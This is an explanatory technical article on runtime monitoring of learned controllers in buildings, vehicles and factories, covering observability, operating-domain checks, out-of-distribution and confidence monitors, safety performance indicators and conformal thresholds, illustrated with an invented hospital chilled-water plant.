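# Monitoring AI components in buildings, vehicles and factories

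## How supervising a learned component differs from supervising a control loop

A learned component is a part of a control system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. These components now choose temperature setpoints in large buildings, inspect parts and guide robots in factories, and drive cars. Monitoring one means watching it in operation and raising a flag when a stated condition fails. Plants had monitoring long before they had learned components, and most of it is still useful because pumps still seize and cables still break. That older monitoring shows whether the equipment is doing what the control system commanded, so it can miss a wrong command from a learned component that healthy equipment carries out correctly.

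### The conventional loop

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that measure and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the loop as a few devices arranged around a process. A sensor measures some physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value the process should hold, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, applies the correction. The cycle repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that sits next to the equipment and runs the same fixed program repeatedly.

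Operators monitor and command many loops at once through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A control server collects field readings at set intervals (5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example), displays them and sends back new setpoints. For each variable, engineers set an acceptable range, bounded by alarm limits, and the response to a value outside it. A historian, the plant's time-series database, stores the readings for later review. Where a failure could injure people or wreck a machine, a separate safety system with its own sensors and logic trips the plant, forcing a shutdown or another safe state regardless of what the ordinary controller is commanding.

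This section uses a hospital's chilled-water plant as an example, with invented details and numbers. Chillers cool water, pumps push it through coils in the air handlers, and the coils cool and dry the air for wards and operating theatres. A sensor in the supply pipe measures the water temperature, and a PLC raises or lowers the chillers' output to hold the setpoint, which the engineers left at 7 °C for years. An alarm sounds when the supply water stays more than 1 °C from the setpoint for ten minutes, and each chiller has an independent cut-out that stops it before water can freeze inside.

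Supervising a control loop works well for three reasons. First, the control logic is readable and fixed. An engineer can open the PLC program, find the line that starts the second chiller and state the conditions under which it will run, and those conditions will be the same next year. Second, an operator can check whether the loop is working by comparing two numbers on a screen, such as a requested water temperature of 7.0 °C and a measured 7.1 °C. Third, most faults push a value past a limit or stop a device from reporting, so an operator can notice them without understanding the cause. When a pump fails, flow drops; when a compressor trips, the water warms; when someone cuts a cable, the reading disappears.

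Comparing the sensor reading with the setpoint misses some faults. If the supply sensor reads 1.5 °C low, the loop will hold the water 1.5 °C too warm while the screen shows a perfect match, and only a check against a reference thermometer will reveal the error. The plant's alarms also don't test whether 7 °C is a sensible setpoint. This causes little concern, because an engineer chose the setpoint for reasons that colleagues can look up and dispute, and it stays at the value the engineer chose.

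### What stops working

Now the hospital installs a learned controller, which takes over choosing the supply-water setpoint. NIST describes nested loops, in which an outer loop supplies the setpoint for an inner one, and the learned controller is the outer loop. Every five minutes, it reads the outdoor temperature and humidity, the return-water temperature, the recent cooling load and the time of day, and outputs a setpoint. Warmer water saves chiller energy and colder water dries the air better, so the best setpoint depends on the weather and the work in the theatres. With each setpoint, the model also outputs a probability that the theatres will stay within their temperature and humidity limits for the next hour. The PLC still runs the inner loop and keeps the setpoint between 6 and 12 °C, so it raises a setpoint of 4 °C to 6 °C.

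One humid afternoon, the controller outputs a chilled-water setpoint of 11 °C when the theatres need 7 °C. The PLC accepts the setpoint because it is within the limits, and the chillers hold the water at 11.0 °C. The deviation alarm does not sound because the water temperature matches the setpoint, and nothing triggers the safety cut-out. No device in the plant is faulty. Forty minutes later, the humidity in a theatre exceeds its limit, and the first alarm comes from a room sensor, if the room has one.

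An engineer can check the water temperature against its target, but has no document to consult on whether 11 °C was the right choice for that afternoon. A conventional component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input that lies between two training examples should get a response that lies between theirs.

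Judging whether an output was right requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report that ground truth is often unavailable while a system runs, so teams watch for shifts in the inputs and predictions instead of measuring accuracy directly. In the hospital, staff have to wait an hour to see whether a setpoint kept the theatres within their limits, and they can't find out if an operator overrides it in the meantime. They never learn whether a warmer setpoint would have worked as well with less energy, because the plant can run at only one setpoint at a time. In a factory that uses a camera to inspect castings, staff may not learn that it missed a crack until a customer returns the casting months later.

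Learned components will make some errors, and the National Academies expect the error rates to be significant. They give several causes, including gaps in the training data, labelling mistakes, and accidental correlations. For example, one image classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The most important cause for monitoring is that training minimises the average error, which tends to improve accuracy on common cases and reduce it on rare ones. Errors therefore cluster in particular conditions.

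Suppose that 1% of the hospital controller's decisions are wrong. It makes 28,800 decisions in 100 days, so 288 are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, there are about three bad setpoints a day, and each is replaced five minutes later, before the building has warmed enough for anyone to notice. If the same 288 errors occur together, they fill one entire day, most likely the hottest and most humid of the hundred, when the operating theatres most need correct setpoints.

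Engineers try to contain the problem by stating the conditions under which a system is designed to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The National Academies give the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daytime and in good weather. The hospital's ODD might be outdoor air below 35 °C with at least two chillers available, which is easy to check with a thermometer and two status signals. A car may need computer vision to recognise fog or rain, and the check is then as error-prone as the component it is meant to guard. Staying inside the ODD also gives less protection than it seems to, because a car on a freeway on a clear day can still encounter a type of vehicle that was missing from the training data.

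A model's own confidence could help in supervising it, but only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, when a calibrated component gives a 0.99 probability that a pedestrian is heading for one of several places, the pedestrian is heading for one of them in 99% of such cases. The National Academies treat calibrated uncertainty as a requirement and add that calibration takes comparatively little data, as long as the data resembles what the system will process after deployment.

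Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead, because calibration is an average. Suppose the hospital's model always outputs 0.90, and the theatres stay within limits after 95% of decisions on ordinary days but only 45% on very humid days, which make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the model would appear perfectly calibrated even though its output on very humid days is twice the actual rate.

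The effects of a change are also harder to trace in a learned component. When an engineer edits a line of the PLC program, a colleague can read the edit and list the outputs that depend on it. Retraining a model can adjust all of its parameters together, often thousands or millions of them, and may shift the output for any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. A new version might fix the problem on humid afternoons but start choosing odd setpoints on cold mornings without anyone noticing.

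| | Conventional control loop | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| What operators can measure | The process value against its setpoint | Inputs, outputs and stated confidence; correctness only at times |
| What counts as a fault | A limit crossed or a device failed | A wrong output, often within every limit and from healthy equipment |
| When the fault shows | Usually in seconds or minutes | When ground truth arrives: an hour later, months later or never |
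| What a change does | Alters what depends on the edited lines | Can alter the output for any input |

### Two meanings of observability

A system's observability is how much engineers can learn about it from the outside. The term has an exact meaning in control theory and a looser one in software.

The exact meaning of observability goes back to Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. He defined the state of a system as the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour. A system is completely observable when measuring its outputs, the variables that can be measured directly, over a finite time is enough to determine its whole state.

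For a linear system there is a simple test. Let the state x be a list of n numbers that evolves as x(k+1) = A x(k), and let the sensors give y(k) = C x(k), where A and C are known, constant matrices. (Known inputs only add terms that one can subtract again.) The successive readings are then

- y(0) = C x(0)
- y(1) = C A x(0)
- y(2) = C A² x(0), and so on up to y(n−1) = C Aⁿ⁻¹ x(0).

These are linear equations for the unknown starting state x(0). They have a unique solution exactly when the matrix made by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning it has n linearly independent rows. If the rank is lower, further readings do not help, because every later row is a linear combination of rows already in the stack.

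Suppose two of the hospital's chillers feed one pipe, and a single sensor reads the average of their outlet temperatures. The state is each chiller's deviation from its target, and both deviations shrink to 0.8 of their size every minute. The stacked matrix then has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4), so its rank is 1 and it fails the test, which requires a rank of 2. If one chiller runs a degree warm and the other a degree cold, the sensor never shows a deviation. If the second chiller's deviation instead shrinks to 0.6 of its size every minute, the second row becomes (0.4, 0.3), the rank is 2, and two readings are enough to recover both temperatures.

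*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes a circuit in which the current at the terminals depends on the difference between a magnetic flux and an electric charge, so measuring the current does not reveal their sum. Gilbert (1963) drew the practical consequence that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that cannot be determined from the available outputs. The remedy is to add a sensor, and the rank test shows whether a proposed one would help.

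Software engineers define "observable" without a rank condition. They call a system observable when its telemetry (logs, metrics, and traces that follow one request through many programs) is rich enough for someone to explain behaviour that nobody foresaw, without first adding new instruments. If the hospital's controller sends no setpoint at 03:10 one night, an engineer can use good telemetry to find out that the controller was waiting for a stalled weather feed.

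If the plant passes Kalman's test, the engineers can use its known equations to reconstruct its present condition, including every water temperature. If the logs also hold every input, the model's version and every intermediate number in its calculation, they can recompute the 11 °C setpoint exactly. They still cannot tell whether it was right, because that depends on what the weather and the surgeons do over the next hour, and on what would have happened at setpoints that nobody tried. Telemetry shows how the model produced an output, but judging that output requires comparing it with something outside the model, either the ground truth or a substitute for it.

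For a plant with a learned component, it is therefore useful to define observability more broadly than either of these definitions does. Observability here means how well people can infer the condition of the whole system, including whether its AI is working correctly, from what they measure and record.

### What "probabilistic" and "evolving" can mean

Almost every account of why learned components are hard to supervise uses the same two adjectives, and each covers several situations that an operator should handle differently.

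A component may be probabilistic because it draws its output at random, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine cybersecurity agencies, notes that engineers usually build such randomness into large language models. An investigator who reruns the logged input after an incident may get a harmless answer, so the log has to contain the original output too. Each test case also has to be run more than once.

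The hospital's controller is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same setpoint. People still call it probabilistic because it is wrong at some statistical rate across many cases, but the randomness comes from the weather and the building, which determine its inputs. Running the calculation again therefore can't catch an error. Given the inputs from that humid afternoon, the controller will return 11 °C every time. Two copies of the same model that vote on the answer will make the same error, whereas a duplicate sensor or PLC in conventional equipment does protect against the random failure of one unit.

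The word can also describe a model that outputs a measure of its uncertainty, such as the hospital controller's probability that the theatres will stay within limits. That probability also comes from a fitted model, so it needs its own checks. If it is reliable, the system can act on it. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may let the vision system recognise the object. Similarly, the hospital controller would choose colder water when the probability is low, even though this uses more energy.

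The source of the uncertainty also matters. Engineers call it epistemic when it results from too little data, in which case more data will reduce it. They call it aleatoric when it comes from noise or from things the sensors do not capture. A better sensor may reduce aleatoric uncertainty but cannot always remove it, since a car's camera cannot see around a corner, for example.

"Evolving" can also mislead, because often the model has not changed but the world around it has. Drift is the usual name for a change, since the model was trained, in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Naveed and colleagues call the first data drift and the second concept drift. Data drift occurs, for example, when the hospital opens a new wing and cooling loads that were rare in the training data become routine. Concept drift occurs when dirt builds up on the cooling coils, for example,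 and weather that once called for water at 9 °C now calls for 7 °C. In that case every input may look familiar, so someone who watches only the inputs will miss the change.

A mismatch between training and reality can also be present from the first day. The National Academies also count cases where the training data never covered part of the ODD, or came from a simulation that differs from real conditions. If the hospital's engineers recorded their baseline of normal behaviour in that first week, they would have recorded such a mismatch as normal.

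A system can also change because people replace the model. Engineers know when such an update happened, and they can keep the old version and compare the two on the same inputs. These updates are hard to avoid. In what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing, a system needs an outer loop in which people detect these new things, collect data on them and retrain the model. If an operator freezes the model to keep its behaviour predictable, the drift accumulates.

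Finally, some components keep learning while they run, adjusting their parameters from each hour's results. Such a component has no release date, and the model that chose the noon setpoint differs slightly from the one that chose the setpoint at nine. If the setpoints creep upwards over a month, the cause may be the weather or the parameters, and the engineers can tell which only if the system saved copies of the model along the way. The hospital's controller does not learn in operation, so any change in its behaviour between vendor updates must come from its inputs.

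## Deciding what to monitor

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, criticise monitoring whatever information happens to be available. The alternative is to start from the harm and work back to a signal, even if that means fitting a sensor the plant doesn't have. On the humid afternoon when the hospital's learned controller asked for water at 11 °C, most of the values in the plant's historian looked normal. The controller's computer had spare capacity, a new setpoint arrived every five minutes, and the water temperature matched it. Monitors built from those values would have detected nothing wrong until the theatre became too humid.

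### From the harm to the signal

Safety engineers can already work backwards from possible losses using Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts, so it suits a plant in which nothing is broken. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to controllers trained by trial and error, describes the method's five steps. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards behind them, draw a diagram of what controls what, identify control actions that could be unsafe, work out why each might occur, and write requirements to prevent them.

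In the hospital, the loss might be a cancelled operation or damp sterile supplies, and the hazard is an operating theatre whose humidity exceeds its limit. The learned controller's only control action is to send a setpoint. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, check each action of an emergency braking system for four kinds of error, and the same checks work here. The controller might send no new setpoint as the weather turns humid, send one that is too warm, send the right one too late, or hold a warm overnight setpoint after surgery has begun.

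The next step is to list the assumptions that must hold to avoid these errors. The outdoor humidity sensor must read correctly, the weather must resemble the training data, the cooling coils must be about as clean as they were when the engineers collected that data, and the running version must be the one they tested. Each assumption needs a signal that would show if it failed.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy find such assumptions by going through the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For each claim, they ask what could undermine it once the system is in service. In their self-driving car example, one claim is that the object detector meets its safety requirement. It would be evidence against this if the fleet missed more than 10% more pedestrians per 1,000 miles than in the tests. Other warning signs are a camera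 that hasn't been calibrated for more than six months, a hardware change, and an unapproved software version. Several of these can be found by checking maintenance and change records, without adding a sensor.

The missed pedestrians are harder to monitor, because a car cannot count the people it failed to detect. This is a general problem with learned perception. A conventional safety monitor checks a property that experts have written down, such as "release the throttle whenever the brake is on", but nobody can write a rule for which pixels make a pedestrian. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such monitors work well when engineers can measure the relevant states and formalise the hazards, but that interpretable properties are difficult to develop for a learned model.

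Engineers therefore use proxies. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe a safety engineer asking for the probability of a missed pedestrian. The detector's developers offer substitutes, such as the model's estimated uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed. They also recommend asking the developers how their function tends to fail, since a formal analysis can overlook failures that the developers know about. Each proxy brings its own assumption. Using estimated uncertainty, for example, assumes that uncertainty rises when the detector is wrong, so that assumption belongs on the list of things to monitor too.

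A monitor's location also affects which faults it detects and how early. Gautham and colleagues simulated a car whose braking controller applied the brakes but did not update the status signal that tells the speed controller to release the throttle. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. A monitor at the braking controller detected the mismatch well before that. Monitors at the speed controller and on the network never detected it, because the speed controller and the network were working correctly with the data they received. When the team instead delayed messages on the network, the network monitor detected the problem before a monitor at the braking controller did.

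This is good evidence for measuring close to the likely cause, but it is limited. The braking logic followed written rules, and the team injected the faults that it had designed the monitors to detect. A learned component can fail for reasons that nobody listed, so it is also worth measuring close to the harm, where a monitor can detect a failure whatever its cause. However, this detects problems later. A humidity sensor in the theatre will catch any bad setpoint, but only once the air is too humid.

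### The time budget

A monitor is useful only if

detection time + decision time + response time < time for the hazard to develop.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its monitor needs ten camera frames to confirm that something is wrong. At 10 frames per second that takes one second, so the car covers 20 m before the monitor raises a flag. Suppose also that the obstacle is 70 m away when the trouble starts and that the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second. A person needs two seconds to take over, and a computer needs 0.2 seconds. In the hospital example, the operating theatre becomes too humid 40 minutes after the bad setpoint. All these numbers, and the others in the table, are invented.

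| | Car, automatic braking | Car, human takeover | Hospital, human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 m | 20 m | 15 min |
| Decision | 4 m | 40 m | 5 min |
| Response | 33 m | 33 m | 15 min |
| Total | 57 m | 93 m | 35 min |
| Available | 70 m | 70 m | 40 min |

At its current speed, the car can stop in time only if it brakes automatically. Using three frames instead of ten would cut the detection distance to 6 m, but stopping with a human takeover would still take 79 m in total, which is too far, and the monitor would probably raise more false alarms. Slowing to 15 m/s would help more, because the original monitor and a human takeover would then need about 64 m, which is within the available distance.

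*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, assigns collisions, contact and loss of balance to automatic protection on the machine, because people are too slow to respond to many of them. People are better at handling ambiguous situations, authorising actions and choosing how to recover, if they have enough time.

An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the danger of relying on a person who isn't ready to respond in time. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, METRO Magazine reported from the investigation's findings. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had added a function that suppressed planned braking for one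 second while the car alerted the safety driver and handed back control. The delay was meant to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. At its final speed of 39 mph, the car would travel 17 m in that second. The NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, found that the driver had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

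Accounts of the alert differ. The agency's preliminary report, which KQED quoted, described the system as "not designed to alert the operator". The report also listed no faults or diagnostic messages, so the car's health checks showed no problem. On either account, the final response depended on the driver. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and they named her distraction as the probable cause. But a team working out a time budget can't assume that the operator will be attentive. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends measuring how long people take to assume control under realistic workloads, and that figure belongs in the decision row.

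### Keeping the monitor independent

Even with plenty of time, a monitor can miss a failure if it relies on the same information as the component it watches. Suppose the hospital's outdoor humidity sensor sticks at a dry reading on a humid day, and the learned controller picks 11 °C as a result. If the monitor calculates the warmest safe setpoint from the same sensor, it will approve 11 °C.

A sensor fault that affects both the controller and the monitor can greatly increase the number of missed errors. Suppose the controller makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and the monitor catches 90% of them, so ten get through. If half of the errors come from a stuck sensor that also keeps the monitor from detecting them, all 50 of those get through, along with 10% of the other 50, for a total of 55. A test without sensor faults would still have shown a 90% catch rate.

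A monitor can share more than sensors with the model it checks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant parts may depend on the same software, communications, calibration or power supply. If a learned monitor shares training data with the model, both are likely to perform poorly in the same rare weather. Full independence is expensive and seldom necessary. For each assumption on its list, a team needs to check whether the event that breaks the assumption would also disable the monitor.

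For the hospital, this suggests a sensor in the duct just after the cooling coil that supplies the theatres. It measures the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense, and so shows directly whether the water is cold enough to dry the air. The learned controller doesn't use this sensor as an input. The dew point in the duct also starts to rise before the theatre becomes too humid, so the sensor gives earlier warning than one in the theatre would.

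### A complete entry

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks for five things to be written down for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. A complete entry for the hospital might look like this, again with illustrative values:

| Entry | Hospital plant |
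|---|---|
| Assumption | The chilled water is cold enough to keep the theatres below 60% relative humidity at 20 °C |
| Signal and update rate | Dew point of the air leaving the theatres' cooling coil, once a minute |
| Threshold | Above 11 °C for five readings in a row, or no valid reading for five minutes |
| Response and deadline | A 7 °C setpoint in force within ten minutes of the flag; the operator sets it, or the PLC does if nobody has acted after five minutes |
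| Responsible authority | The duty operator confirms the event; the plant engineer decides when the learned controller may resume |

The threshold comes from the humidity limit. Air at 20 °C and 60% relative humidity has a dew point of about 12 °C, and the people in the theatre add moisture, so the supply air needs a lower dew point than that. The second condition in the threshold covers failure of the monitor, since a dead sensor would otherwise look the same as a day without alerts.

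The deadline depends on how long each step takes. The dew point passes 11 °C ten minutes after the bad setpoint, and the flag is raised five readings later, at minute 15. Colder water needs 15 minutes to take effect and the limit is at minute 40, so the new setpoint has to be in force by minute 25. That leaves ten minutes after the flag. The operator has the first five to look for another explanation, and the PLC's automatic step is there in case the operator is away from the desk.

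Teams most often neglect the response and the authority, because a signal can be charted without them. The hospital's controller already outputs a probability that the theatres will stay within limits. If that probability falls to 0.6 and nobody has the job of acting on it, the number doesn't make the plant any safer. The signal may still be worth logging for later investigation, but the team shouldn't count it as protection.

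### Safety performance indicators

The entry above protects the theatres on a particular afternoon. Over months, the hospital also needs to know whether its reasons for trusting the controller still hold. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). UL describes its standard as claim-based, meaning that it prescribes the topics a safety case must address. The standard mainly covers vehicles that operate without human intervention, but SPIs are just as useful in a building.

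An SPI consists of a measured quantity and a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains why all the parts matter. A camera that misses 1% of objects may or may not be good enough, depending on the car's other sensors, so the 1% means little without a threshold. Smooth cornering is a performance indicator that passengers care about, but it is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. In the hospital, the claim might be that the learned controller rarely lets the supply air get too damp, and the SPI might be no more than two dew-point flags in 100 days. After a third flag in that period, the engineers would revisit the safety case, even if operators had dealt with all three in time.

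Ordinary performance indicators can improve while safety gets worse. Warmer water saves chiller energy, so the bad setpoint of 11 °C would have improved the hospital's energy figures. Average accuracy can also rise as safety declines. Suppose one version of the controller is right 98% of the time on ordinary days and 90% on very humid days, which make up a tenth of the total. Its average is 97.2%. An update raises accuracy to 99.5% on ordinary days but lowers it to 80% on very humid days. The average rises to 97.55%, while errors double on the very humid days, which are the most dangerous.

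A safety performance indicator (SPI) may be useless as an alarm. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident could be within that limit, and only data from the whole fleet can show whether the rate is too high. An individual car could not act on that information while driving.

Incident counts are lagging indicators, which register harm or failure after it has happened. Leading indicators give earlier warning. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) use a fairly simple leading indicator in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They studied a detector of traffic cones that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing. For every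 frame in operation, their safety performance indicator compares the share of nearby cones that the detector missed with a threshold. Frames without a violation gradually raise confidence in the claim about the detector, and violations lower it at once. They ran this in a simulator, which supplied the true position of every cone. A real car doesn't have those positions, so its operator would need a proxy or a sample of frames that people have labelled.

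A violated SPI shows that a claim is false, but Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can also fail while its SPI stays within the threshold. They add that a large safety case has too many claims for SPIs to cover them all, and that a warning may come too late for anyone to act. These are arguments rather than field results, and there is little research to settle them. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents and found only 14 that mainly address whether validity lasts.

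Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a loss occurs and none of the lower-level SPIs has been violated, the set is incomplete. In the hospital, an operating theatre might exceed its humidity limit while the dew point in the duct stays at 9 °C, perhaps because someone propped open a door to a humid corridor. The safety case would have assumed closed doors without stating it, and the engineers could then add that assumption to the list and choose a signal for it.

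## Signals from the inputs and the model

The dew-point sensor in the hospital's duct gives a warning only after the learned controller has sent a bad setpoint and the air has started getting damper. A monitor that checks the controller's inputs, or the intermediate values in its calculation, can raise a flag before the PLC acts on the setpoint. But it has to predict an error without seeing the consequences, and the evidence so far suggests that this is hard.

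Such a monitor can check whether the system is inside its ODD, whether the current input resembles the training data, or whether this particular model is likely to be wrong on it. An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD). An input on which the model gives a wrong answer is out-of-model-scope (OMS), even if it resembles the training data. Suppose that on the humid afternoon the outdoor air was at 31 °C and two chillers were available, so the hospital was inside its ODD. The training data may also have included many similar afternoons. The input was still OMS because the model's setpoint of 11 °C was wrong.

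When a monitor flags an output, the system can reject it and fall back to a simpler controller, a restricted mode or a safe stop.

### Is the system inside its operating conditions?

An ODD check is a list of rules that runs before the model. Engineers express each operating condition as a range for a measurable quantity and choose a sensor to measure it. The check rejects the input if a reading is missing or out of range. The hospital's check would compare the outdoor temperature with 35 °C and count the chillers with a ready signal. Engineers can verify the check as they would a PLC program because it consists of a few readable comparisons.

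*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests monitors of all three kinds on a vision system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. Its ODD check uses six numbers from position and attitude sensors. For example, the aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. The stated ODD also requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a fully visible runway, but the check omits these conditions because the records attached to the images don't include weather or lighting. An image taken in fog would pass if the six numbers were within range. Any team that writes an ODD check should also list the conditions it can't measure, since a pass doesn't show that those conditions are met.

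### Does the input resemble the training data?

The input check in the runway experiment reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers calculated these for every training image, fitted a curve to the distribution of each number, and set cutoffs for extreme values, such as the most extreme 1%. In operation, the check calculates the same four numbers for a new image and rejects it if any is extreme. It doesn't need labelled data or the model's output.

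Checking one number at a time misses unusual combinations. The hospital's training data might include many days at 31 °C and many at 85% relative humidity but hardly any with both. A day with both would still pass because each value is common on its own. Brightness and edge measurements also carry little information about what is in a picture, so an image of a runway with a lorry parked on it could pass. Detecting a change in content requires a method that represents content, such as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

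### Is this model likely to be wrong here?

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. If the activations for a new input are unlike those that accompanied correct answers in training, the network's answer is less trustworthy. Researchers often publish methods based on this comparison as OOD detectors, but the runway paper classes them as OMS monitors because unusual activations can come from either an unusual input or the model mishandling an ordinary one.

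One way to measure "unlike" is the Mahalanobis distance, d, given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the list of activations for the new input, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly pairs of them vary together. Suppose there are two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1. The point (2, −2) is equally far from the average in ordinary terms, but its distance is 8.9, because the training data contain almost nothing like it. The monitor rejects an input when the distance exceeds a threshold.

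A box check is cruder and faster. Engineers run the training data through the model, group similar activations into clusters, and record the smallest and largest value of each activation in each cluster. These limits define a box around each cluster, and the monitor rejects an input whose activations fall outside all the boxes. Clustering matters because a single box from −3 to 3 on both axes would let (2, −2) through.

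The boxes should be built only from activations for inputs that the model classified correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that one image classifier was wrong on 127 of its 50,000 training images, and that the activations for such images often lay far from the rest of their class and stretched the boxes. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no increase in false alarms.

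#### Confidence

A classifier's last layer gives a raw score z for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The largest of these is usually called the model's confidence, and the simplest OMS monitor rejects any output whose confidence is below a threshold.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the model's scores. Suppose a factory's inspection model gives a casting scores of 6 for "sound" and 2 for "cracked", so its confidence is 98.2%. Then someone leaves a glove on the belt, and the scores are 3 and −1. Both are lower because the glove looks little like a casting of either kind, but the difference is still 4, so the confidence is still 98.2%. The energy score, an alternative, uses log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is about 6.0 for the casting and 3.0 for the glove, so a threshold between the two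 would catch the glove.

In one test on robots, models' confidence in their outputs was a poor predictor of failure. Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the knife in the bowl", and output the robot's movements. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues tested ways to predict when these models will fail. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one; guessing gives 0.5. In simulation, four confidence measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own outputs had average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.62 on tasks that weren't used to train the failure detectors.

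#### Disagreement

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same job from different random starting points or on different parts of the training data. Engineers run them all on the same input and measure how much their answers differ. If five versions of the hospital's controller choose setpoints between 7.0 and 7.3 °C, the training data probably determined the answer. If they choose 7, 8, 9, 10.5 and 11 °C, the models are filling a gap in the training data in different ways, and the PLC should fall back to 7 °C.

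Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that share training data can make the same errors. Running five models also takes about five times as much computing as running one. If a model draws its outputs at random, sampling it several times and measuring the spread takes less computing. In *SAFE*'s simulations, this method had average AUCs of 0.62 to 0.71 on held-out tasks, higher than those from the probabilities. Drawing ten samples instead of one made one robot model take 1.5 times as long and another 2.2 times as long.

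#### Consistency over time

The world usually changes smoothly, so abrupt changes in a model's output are suspicious. An object detector may label something a pedestrian in one frame and a bicycle in the next, or lose a car for a frame and find it again. A monitor can count such events without the correct labels. At the hospital, a monitor could flag setpoints that alternate between 7 and 11 °C while the weather is steady.

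This check can't detect a steady error. On the humid afternoon the controller would have chosen 11 °C every five minutes, so a consistency monitor would not have flagged the error.

### Choosing the threshold with conformal prediction

Apart from the ODD rules, each of these checks produces a number, and someone has to decide how large it may become. Split conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit. It requires a set of calibration cases that engineers kept out of training and for which they know the ground truth. They calculate a score for each of the n cases, choose an acceptable error rate α, and set the threshold q to the k-th smallest score, where

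k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new case then has a score of at most q with a probability of at least 1 − α.

Suppose the hospital's model also forecasts the humidity of an operating theatre an hour ahead, and the score is the difference between forecast and measurement. With 999 calibration scores and a 1% error target, k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 4 percentage points, a forecast of 57% becomes a range of 53% to 61%. The range extends past the theatre's 60% limit, so the controller should choose colder water.

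The guarantee comes from ranking the new score together with the 999 old ones. If the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, it exceeds the threshold only 1% of the time, when it is one of the ten largest. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces a wide range.

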